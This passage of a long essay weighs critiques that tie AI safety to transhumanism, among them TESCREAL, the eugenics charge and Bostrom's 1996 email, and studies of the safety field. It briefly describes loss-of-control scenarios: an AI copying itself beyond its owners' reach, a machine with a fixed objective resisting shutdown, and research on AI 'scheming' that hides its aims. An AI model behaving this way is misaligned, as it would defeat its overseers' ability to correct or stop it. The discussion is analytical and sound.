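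Transhumanists gave Carrico three quite different answers. Michael Anissimov, later the Singularity Institute's media director, accepted the description. According to Amor Mundi (2009), he wrote that he openly embraced all three goals and called them "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Carrico replied there that they were not the sort of thing anyone could achieve.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, called Carrico's blog "remarkably insightful" in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (Cannon, 2008). The following year he agreed that superlative talk was nonsensical and did practical harm, but in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (Cannon, 2009) he denied that transhumanism needed it. Carrico thought that a transhumanism without superlatives would be no different from his own politics of universal healthcare and personal choice. That seems hasty, because a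 transhumanist who never mentions immortality can still want medicine to stop ageing, which few campaigners for public healthcare have ever demanded.

The third answer came from a commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" and replied to Carrico on his blog in ten points. Utilitarian conceded that literal immortality was radically unlikely, that transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts, and that Goertzel had made ridiculous claims about how soon and how cheaply he could build AI. Utilitarian also agreed that large companies, universities and governments would do more of the work than transhumanists expected, which is what happened.

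Utilitarian rejected the comparison with religion as an argument. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for the same reason, but only antibiotics cure infections, so a critic has to examine the claims themselves. Carrico declined to examine whether superintelligence was possible until its advocates could say what "intelligent" meant, and he put the chance of the scenarios under discussion close to zero. Researchers still disagree about what the word means, but the progress METR has measured makes a probability near zero very hard to defend.

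Another participant told a story that supports Carrico's argument. The commenter recalled that in 2004 a man close to the Singularity Institute told the SL4 mailing list he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and nobody there seemed to find this odd. The list had filtered out most of the sceptics, so few people remained who would have found the claim absurd. Utilitarian agreed that a lone amateur had practically no chance of destroying the world this way.

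Carrico feared that talk about existential risks would justify more police power and defence spending, in the style of the war on terror, though he did not object to discussing the risks democratically. That part of his critique has lasted best. In 2019 Bostrom suggested that preventing the worst uses of new technology might require surveillance of everyone on Earth, and both Thiel and the critics of 2023 attacked him for it. Carrico also predicted that Bostrom, whom he considered an original thinker, would damage his reputation by associating with Yudkowsky. Bostrom's reputation did suffer, but mostly because of something he had written himself.

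### Seven movements in one bundle

In 2023 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gave the critique a name, TESCREAL, that spread much further than "superlative". Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and then founded the research institute DAIR. Torres, a philosopher, once belonged to the circle they now criticise. Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacked it in their second published paper. They later became a longtermist before turning against that as well.

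In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres asked why so many rich organisations wanted to build AGI, which has no agreed definition. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepted that profit was part of the answer but not all of it. Gebru and Torres attributed the rest to seven sets of ideas whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

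They gave four reasons for treating the seven as one bundle, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out in a summary of the paper:

- They have a common history. All seven are connected with transhumanism, which eugenicists first developed, and the same people turn up in several of the present-day communities.
- They have a common story about the end of the world, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction.
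- They share discriminatory attitudes, shown in particular by their preoccupation with IQ.
- They have great influence, thanks to rich supporters in the technology industry.

Gebru and Torres wrote about people who welcome AI as well as people who fear it. Their list of rich supporters puts Musk, Altman and Andreessen beside Tallinn, Moskovitz and Buterin, and they call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". They also limited their claim. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular digest of the paper, stresses that the claim concerns the beliefs driving the race, not those of everybody who works on AI.

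The seven links are not equally strong:

| Movement | What ties it to the others | What loosens the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism and Extropianism | More defined both | Many transhumanists rejected the Extropians' politics |
| Singularitarianism | Yudkowsky traced its ideas to the first two | He gave up the case for haste within a few years |
| Cosmism | Goertzel and Prisco moved in the same circles | It had little effect on AI safety |
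| Rationalism | Yudkowsky founded it, partly to recruit people to work on AI | Many readers came for the essays or the Harry Potter story |
| Effective altruism | Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, and the movement's donors later paid for AI safety | Its founders began with poverty and health |
| Longtermism | Greaves and MacAskill built on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* | A person can value future people without wanting them to be posthuman |

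The bundle is a fair description of how certain founders, arguments and donors were connected, but a poor guide to what any particular member believes.

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepted the first half of that judgement. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan pointed out that Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI, yet argue from the same assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will be the biggest influence on it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan compared this with American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats believe in elections, free speech and equal laws, and would need a name for these shared beliefs.

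Brennan accused Torres of the kind of mistake someone would make by concluding that Republicans and Democrats have the same programme. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan's complaint applies more to how people use the label than to the paper itself, which is carefully worded. People of Color in Tech (May 2023) reported that Gebru had placed Yoshua Bengio in the bundle because he wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped invent modern neural networks, had no part in the Extropian circle, and citing Bostrom's argument did not make him a member of Bostrom's movement.

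James Hughes, who had attacked the Extropians' politics in 2002, wrote a harsher reply with the researcher Eli Sennesh in 2023. They said Gebru and Torres were reasoning like conspiracy theorists by linking elites, institutions and a few offensive opinions. They wanted a left-wing futurism, and complained that the acronym hid the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies.

The word "conspiracy" is wrong because these overlaps are public. Yudkowsky described the Extropian origins of his ideas in 2000, the Singularity Summits published their speakers' names, and MIRI lists its donors on its website. Hughes and Sennesh are right, though, that a wing of transhumanism is missing. Hughes himself spent years arguing that governments should regulate enhancement and distribute it fairly, and leaving him out makes the movement look more uniform than it was.

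### The charge of eugenics

Gebru and Torres's gravest accusation is that transhumanism descends from eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wanted "desirable" people to have more children and others to have fewer, and it led to forced sterilisation in several countries. The second, in which they include transhumanism, began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Globaia lists their main evidence for this descent, including that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leader of the British Eugenics Society.

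Huxley's role is real, but alone it is weak evidence that modern transhumanism is eugenic. Max More built the modern movement some thirty years later from libertarian economics, cryonics and science fiction. Judging ideas by their ancestry would also implicate statistics, although a hospital that calculates a correlation is not practising eugenics. Galton, who invented the statistical measure of correlation, was a eugenicist. So was Ronald Fisher, who did more than almost anyone to create modern statistics and whose theorem the founders of effective accelerationism borrowed.

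A better version of the charge is that Galton and many transhumanists both rank intelligence very high among human qualities and want more of it. Yudkowsky's 2007 argument for raising a healthy child's IQ is a mild example. The main reply is that the first eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should have children, whereas the Extropians held that individuals should decide about their own bodies. That difference is large, but it does not answer people with disabilities who worry that many private choices, made under the same social pressure, could have much the same result as a state policy.

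Critics repeatedly cite two quotations as proof of discriminatory attitudes, and People of Color in Tech used both. One is Bostrom's mention of "dysgenic pressures" in his 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until the species declines. He listed this among the "crunches", one of his categories of existential risk, and used the vocabulary of the early eugenicists. But he added that average IQ scores had been rising and that genetic change is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant. It is therefore misleading to say that the danger particularly concerned him.

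The other is a sentence by Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, who wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation. He added "other things being equal", which softens the claim without removing it. If the far future matters most, and some people's work affects it more, then their lives are worth more as a means of improving it. Anyone who finds that repugnant has found a real problem with judging lives by their distant effects. As Brennan notes, the movement's large donors divide their money between people alive now and people not yet born, and they still pay for malaria nets in Africa despite Beckstead's conclusion.

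### Bostrom's email

The critics' most damaging evidence came from the Extropians list. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, joined a discussion there about whether people should state uncomfortable opinions as bluntly as possible. As an example, he endorsed a racist generalisation about intelligence, and he used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear that statement. Messages from that period were supposed to stay private.

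In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the archives for embarrassing material. He published the message himself with an apology, calling it disgusting and saying he repudiated it completely. He recalled that he had also apologised on the list within a day of sending it. The apology made matters worse for many readers. He rejected the slur without reservation, but wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes explain any difference between groups and would leave that question to others. He added that he did not support eugenics in the common sense of the term.

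Torres publicised the email widely, and critics came to cite it regularly as evidence that racism runs through the whole bundle. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, condemned Bostrom's words. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him in August of that year that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

The email is strong evidence about one influential man, Bostrom, at 23, and some evidence about a list where people prized bluntness and could write such a thing under their own names. His 2023 response was evasive on the point that mattered most to the people he had insulted. The email may also help explain why so few Black researchers have felt at home in the field. It has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would share human values, because Bostrom's 1998 argument that a clever mind may have bad aims does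 not rank human groups and would be equally strong or weak if someone else had made it.

### Whether "safety" serves the builders

The last part of the TESCREAL paper deals with present harm. Gebru and Torres reason from ordinary engineering:

1. To test whether a product is safe, an engineer has to know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it.
2. Companies describe AGI as a system that can do anything.
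3. Nobody can therefore design adequate tests for it.
4. The attempt to build it has already produced systems with no defined purpose, which are unsafe for the same reason.

These critics also object that training such systems uses a great deal of energy and enormous collections of data that nobody has examined properly, and that the damage falls hardest on groups that already have least. They argue that companies can shift blame from themselves to the machine by describing their systems as humanlike, and that a company that presents AGI as a danger to the species can call itself a safety organisation while it goes on selling unsafe products. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* makes this last complaint central to its summary, saying that AGI's builders use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

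Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build an "everything system" and build well-defined, well-scoped ones instead. Yudkowsky also wants nobody to build AGI, and like them he says its makers cannot show that it is safe. Unlike him, Gebru and Torres doubt that AGI can ever be what its builders promise.

Step 3 of their argument is too strong. An evaluator can test for one particular danger, such as help with a chemical weapon, without listing everything else the system might do. Such tests cannot show that no dangers remain, so the weaker claim that nobody can certify an AGI as engineers certify a bridge still holds. The recommendation also has a gap, because a system that only designed viruses would be well-scoped but could be more dangerous than a chatbot.

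The complaint about companies calling themselves safety organisations is the hardest to dismiss, because the history supports much of it. OpenAI's founders presented their company as the responsible alternative to Google, and it became one of the leaders of the race. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, goes further in a working paper and argues that transhumanists followed a strategy. In this account, they first recast their programme as a humanitarian effort to save lives, then placed it inside effective altruism under the name of longtermism. They recast their old optimism as concern about risk, but kept calling for the same technologies.

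There is some evidence that transhumanists repackaged their ideas to look more academic. Bostrom announced in 1998 that he wanted to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline. His institute later adopted a more academic name for uploading, and the Singularity Institute gave itself a more academic name too. But the turn towards risk was not a disguise for transhumanism. When Bostrom argued for safety over speed in 1998, he did so on a mailing list read mostly by other transhumanists, where he had no public to impress. Yudkowsky gave up the project he had founded an institute to carry out when he became convinced of the risk. Karnofsky came from charity evaluation and Ord from work on global poverty, and neither had a transhumanist programme to conceal.

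Money is a better measure of who benefits. According to Jaiswal, the paper claims that present and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Very little of that went to the institutes that warned about AI. No donor gave MIRI or Oxford's institute more than a few tens of millions of dollars, while Microsoft alone has put over $10 billion into OpenAI in the hope of a return. DAIR points to one large gift to an institute that warned about AI, the $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received from Buterin. But in March 2023 that institute organised an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems, and it is hard to see how the builders of AGI gained from that.

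Concern about AI safety has helped some AI developers, but it has also led people to fund campaigns to stop them. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor whom Gebru and Torres group with AI safety advocates under the label TESCREAL, named existential risk among his enemies. His opposition suggests that warnings about extinction don't mainly benefit AI companies.

### Thought experiments and the danger of believing them

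Torres also argues that the ideas themselves are dangerous, because people who believe paradise is at stake might do anything to protect it. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres cites Bostrom's 2002 view that pre-emptive force should remain an option and his 2019 discussion of worldwide surveillance. Torres also points to Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it.

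Brennan answers that moral philosophy is full of horrible thought experiments that hardly anyone acts on. Most people who worry about AI expect it within decades and fear for those alive today, so they do not need to appeal to a minute chance of saving trillions. Brennan also thinks longtermism would often strengthen ordinary priorities. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at about one in a thousand, which amounts to eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Someone who also counts future generations has a far stronger reason to cut emissions.

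Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce it without some threat of military action. That is a fair point about treaties, but it does less to remove the worry about the surveillance Bostrom discusses, because a state able to watch everybody could do great harm whether or not the danger it guarded against was real.

Brennan then attacks Torres's own hopes, quoting their call to slow or halt technological innovation. Brennan points out that before modern economies, half of all children died before age fifteen, but allows that Torres may have overstated the case. Either way, the reply changes the subject, since a reader can reject Torres's ideal society and still want to know whether the people building AGI have inherited bad ideas.

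### Becker's *More Everything Forever*

Adam Becker, an American science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, took the critique to a general audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He traces the technology industry's plans for superintelligence, endless life and colonies in space through Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the effective altruists, Musk and Andreessen. Becker argues that this outlook attracts rich people because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, fits a business that has to keep growing, and promises escape from death and all other limits. The last reason is close to Carrico's 2007 argument.

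Becker's best chapters ask whether the plans are physically possible, and their arguments don't depend on who influenced whom. He is pessimistic about Mars, where settlers would face radiation, poisonous soil and almost no air. He is also sceptical of perpetual growth, and a rough calculation supports him. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off nearly 4 × 10²⁶. If use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it rises about tenfold every century, so humanity would need the Sun's whole output in a little over 1,300 years. About eleven centuries later it would need the output of a hundred billion suns, roughly the entire galaxy.

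That is a serious objection to the "perpetual progress" in More's Principles and to effective accelerationists' hope of capturing ever more energy. It does not apply to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, whose argument does not require growth after people have settled the stars.

Becker is less convincing on AI. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could raise without limit, and he thinks talk of extinction distracts from what the industry is doing now. It is reasonable to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, and the uneven record of AI agents in 2026 supports him. But a machine does not need unlimited intelligence to become dangerous, and intelligence does not need to be a single quantity. Becker also wrote before AI systems were doing a large share of the research at the companies that make them.

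### The charge applied to safety research

The most recent critique to use the shared history, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), includes data. It starts from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro think AI safety does the same when it treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as merely bias. They cite Gebru and Torres, who trace the field to eugenics, and conclude that its neglect of racism comes from those roots and is not an accident.

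Silva and Oduro first cite the frameworks in which AI companies state what would make them hold back a model. Nearly all cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most omit the risk that a model will treat Black people worse in housing, employment or the courts. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA's framework, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in everyday use.

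They then used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, or from about 35 a year to about 1,300, and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it a central subject. Only 11 per cent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

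The figures show a real separation, but they are not enough to support the historical claim. Silva and Oduro had the models put each paper in exactly one class, and they defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to include misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial discrimination therefore counted as ethics by definition. Papers focused on race are also rare in the rest of machine learning, where most researchers have nothing to do with the Extropians. The models found 254 such papers, and 55 per cent of them appeared at three small ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the large technical conferences, or roughly one in 600. At that rate, chance alone would produce only three or four among the safety papers.

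The dangers in the company frameworks also have other origins. Governments were trying to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons long before anyone wrote about seed AI. Of these dangers, only loss of control clearly comes from the tradition of Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) offers a way to keep the criticism without the argument about the field's origins. It borrows a distinction that philosophers make about justice. Everyone shares the vague concept of justice, but people hold different conceptions of what it requires. On this view, the TESCREAL critique applies to the conception of AI safety that gives AGI a grand place in human history, but not to the concept itself. Critics can then argue for a better conception without treating everyone who works on safety as tainted. NVIDIA's clause on discrimination is a small example of such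 a change, and the company could add it without first settling where the field came from.

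## Whether concern about AI depends on transhumanism

Critics such as Gebru, Torres and Silva treat the origins of AI safety as a reason to distrust it. One form of this reasoning is the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from, even though its origin has no bearing on its truth.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry quickly pointed out the Nazi precedent. The history was irrelevant, because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

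Boudry nevertheless thinks that a belief's origin often matters, and that it matters more when there is less independent evidence for the belief. If a man says the CIA is tapping his phone, and his friends learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, they will stop taking the claim seriously because nothing else supports it, though it could still be true.

Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that learning a belief came from an unreliable source usually removes the reason for holding it without showing that it is false. A belief that came from looking at a cat in daylight is probably true, because eyesight is reliable. But a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a person consulted one doesn't show that their belief is false. To show that, a critic would have to trace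 the belief to a source that is usually wrong, and such sources are rare.

If the Extropians list was an unreliable source, someone who fears superintelligence only because people on the list did has no good reason for the fear. But the list's unreliability would not show that superintelligence is safe, so that person should look at the arguments.

### When the origin is fair evidence

Most people cannot check claims about AI for themselves, so they rely on experts. Agreement among ten experts is strong evidence if each reached the view separately, but much weaker if the same few people trained, funded and selected them.

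*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes a field that fits the weaker case. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training that brings newcomers into the field. METR has hired people from effective altruism's funding and recruiting organisations. Even professional alignment researchers must win the trust of existing members before they can join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong.

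People who think the danger from AI is negligible seldom apply for jobs preventing it, so the average specialist in a poll will give a high estimate whether or not the danger is high. Transformer also cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They warn that worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

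Such doubts apply most to estimates that rest on judgement, such as the probability of extinction. They apply less to METR's time horizons, because outsiders can reanalyse the data, and one who did found that the trend held up. The field is also less uniform than its funding suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but there was more opposition to that view than the interviewer had expected.

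### The argument, premise by premise

The basic case for worrying about AI does not ask anyone to trust the experts. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People may build machines that exceed human ability at most of the tasks that give people power over the world.
2. Great ability does not guarantee good aims.
3. People may fail to correct or stop such a machine if its aims are bad.
4. The loss would then be grave, and might include the death of everyone.
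5. People therefore have a strong reason to reduce the danger before they build such machines.

A person who hopes to be uploaded has to believe that a program could be conscious and could be the same person as the brain it copied. Someone who thinks machines may exceed human ability need not believe either. A machine that plans well, writes software and persuades people could be dangerous even if it felt nothing. The premise may still be wrong, and Becker doubts that intelligence is something a machine could raise without limit. If he is right, this undermines the transhumanists' hopes as well as their fears.

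The claim that a highly capable agent can have bad aims does not depend on transhumanism either. Yudkowsky rejected it when Bostrom argued for it in 1998, and Christians have for centuries pictured a devil who is far cleverer than any human and wholly evil.

Transhumanist ideas did shape the early arguments that control might fail. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked designers to prepare for an AI that became superintelligent within hours and acquired nanotechnology. A reader who finds both unlikely should also think a sudden takeover less likely. But control could also fail in more ordinary ways that don't require any technology from *Engines of Creation*. An AI might copy itself to computers its owners cannot reach, or people might hand over so many decisions to it that switching it off would stop banks and hospitals from working.

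Bostrom's definition of existential risk does depend on a posthuman future, because he counts it as a disaster if humanity never becomes posthuman. But the premise above concerns only death, which is bad on nearly every moral view. Transhumanism can even weaken the case for caution, as in More's argument from ageing.

The two groups would also disagree about which outcomes count as disasters. If everyone alive chose to be uploaded and no biological humans remained, many transhumanists would call it a success, while many religious people would call it the end of humanity. But people would have chosen that future, so the disagreement does not affect the danger of a machine that overrides their choices.

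### Whether the danger outranks present harms

The four premises do not establish the stronger claim that some people make, that preventing an AI catastrophe matters more than dealing with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring.

One way to justify giving AI priority over other problems is to argue that the danger is high. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, so the argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 800,000, about as many people as die worldwide in five days. That is still a great many deaths, but not enough to put AI far ahead of other problems.

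At low probabilities, future people carry the argument. Suppose a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million:

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| People born on Earth over the next million years, at 100 million a year | 10¹⁴ | 100 million |
| Biological humans across the Virgo Supercluster, for one century | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ |
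| Uploaded minds in the same region, for one century | 10³⁸ | 10³² |

The last two rows use Bostrom's figures from *Astronomical Waste*, and the idea of uploaded minds comes from transhumanism. But future people outweigh the living by more than ten thousand to one even in the row for people on Earth, where nobody uploads, lives longer or leaves the planet. The stronger claim therefore depends on there being a very large number of future people, who can be ordinary humans.

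Philosophers with no connection to the Extropians have reached similar conclusions. The newsletter Future Matters quotes the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that even people inclined to count only existing lives should admit they might be wrong and give possible lives some value. If a future life on Earth counts for only a hundredth of a present one, the project is still worth a million lives.

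De Lazari-Radek and Singer add the condition that people must have some understanding of what will reduce the risk, which is the hardest part of the claim to defend. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, whereas a regulator can check whether a new rule has reduced discrimination in lending. A project might also increase the risk, as the early warnings may have done by encouraging people to build AGI, and the table would then show lives lost.

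The number of future people is uncertain too. The podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, with the philosopher David Thorstad, discusses whether to estimate it from how many people the universe could hold or from ordinary population forecasts. Forecasters cannot predict populations anywhere near a million years ahead, so the 10¹⁴ in the table is also a guess, though a more modest one.

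The make-up of the AI safety community is fair evidence on the question of priorities. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 63.9 per cent of LessWrong members favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, and 67.1 per cent are atheists. People who add up outcomes will find the table more persuasive than people who think they owe most to those already suffering. Agreement on LessWrong that extinction comes first is therefore as much evidence about its members' moral outlook as about AI.

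A person can also accept that advanced AI is dangerous without ranking that danger above other harms. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions, works on present and near-future harms. It writes in its *Position Paper* that it takes long-term risks seriously but does not accept AGI as the sole focus.

### People who reached the worry by other routes

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, published a warning about learning machines in the journal *Science* in 1960. His argument required only a fast machine that learned, not superintelligence or nanotechnology. He described checkers programs that learned from practice to beat the people who wrote them. He argued that machines work so much faster than people that someone might notice a mistake too late to intervene, so people had better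 be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they wanted. He also compared the machine to a slave, whom a master wants to be both intelligent and obedient, and thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical account, traces the culture of AI safety to cybernetics as well as transhumanism. Cybernetics began before Max More was born.

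I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. Transhumanists read him closely. Vinge quoted him in 1993, and Yudkowsky's seed AI is a version of his idea, so Good and Yudkowsky are not independent sources of the concern. But Good's paper shows that concern about controlling AI existed 23 years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

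Three of the best-known AI researchers who now share the worry came from ordinary computer science:

- Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016. He argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people stop them.
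- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had noticed that thousands of copies of a program can each learn something different and share it almost at once, while people have to teach one another slowly.
- Yoshua Bengio changed his mind after seeing what ChatGPT could do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident of design or through misuse.

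None of the three is a clean test of whether concern about AI depends on transhumanism, because they all knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments by the time they spoke out. But they had the expertise to notice if those arguments misdescribed real machines, and they had little to gain socially by agreeing. David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered AI safety "very fringe". The three researchers' support doesn't show that the profession agrees. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken.

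### Studies of today's field

Researchers have tried to find out how much of AI safety still belongs to the community that grew out of the mailing lists, and their answers depend largely on where they look.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, analysed the AI safety community's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. These members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how others think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims.

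That advice is sound where there is little independent evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the same study for the finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and for the danger that they will all come to think alike. Its code would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. But Ahmed and colleagues chose activities in which effective altruists were already prominent and deliberately left out other communities, so their study shows how one community works but not what share of all safety research it produces.

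Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, began with published papers instead. They searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research for work that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the total, about one in seven, after reading titles, abstracts and then full texts.

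Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify what it sees. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on superintelligence and existential risk. They concluded that AI safety continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe, and that people can take part without believing in existential risk.

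Their method favoured that result. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data, and they left out the forums and most of the unreviewed papers where people worried about superintelligence usually publish. They acknowledge these omissions and say they do not want to diminish the importance of existential risk. Their search also ended before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro counted at conferences up to 2025. The review is good evidence that much safety work has nothing to do with transhumanism, but it cannot show how large the strand concerned with loss of control has become.

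Even researchers in that strand now work largely on problems that anyone can describe without mentioning its history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) dates the field's beginning to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into a technical programme. The 2016 paper, which Amodei and Christiano wrote with others, uses the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, switch off its camera so that it cannot see any mess, or try mopping an electrical socket to find out what happens. Its designers would have to solve these problems even if they knew nothing about transhumanism.

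### Opponents of transhumanism who want limits on AI

Some of the people who now campaign for limits on AI think transhumanism is wicked. Steve Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster and former adviser to President Donald Trump, regularly features Joe Allen, a writer who campaigns against transhumanism, on his programme *War Room*. *The Theocracy of Machines*, in the Christian magazine *Salvo*, introduces a *War Room* segment in which Allen attacks the "transhumanist vision" of Musk and the musician Grimes as a mixture of technological utopia and the occult. Allen has also interviewed Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, about the risk of extinction.

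In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim did too, according to the Future of Life Institute, as did Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Soares, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), a Reuters report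 in The Star, presents Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right.

The same institute announced a broader document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March 2026. It opposes a "race to replace" people at work and in making decisions, and warns of an "influential fringe" in favour of "altering or replacing humanity itself". Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among those behind it. Bannon, Bengio and the DeepMind co-founder Suleyman signed the declaration.

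On 15 September 2026 Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. But he shared Sanders's anger at the technology companies, and said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". According to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), Bannon blames those companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate AI.

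These alliances are strong evidence that a person can support limits on AI while rejecting transhumanism, but weaker evidence that the worry about AI arose independently of transhumanism. Tallinn and Musk were early supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and Tallinn had earlier donated to the Singularity Institute, so the campaign reached Bannon partly through the network that he and Allen condemn.

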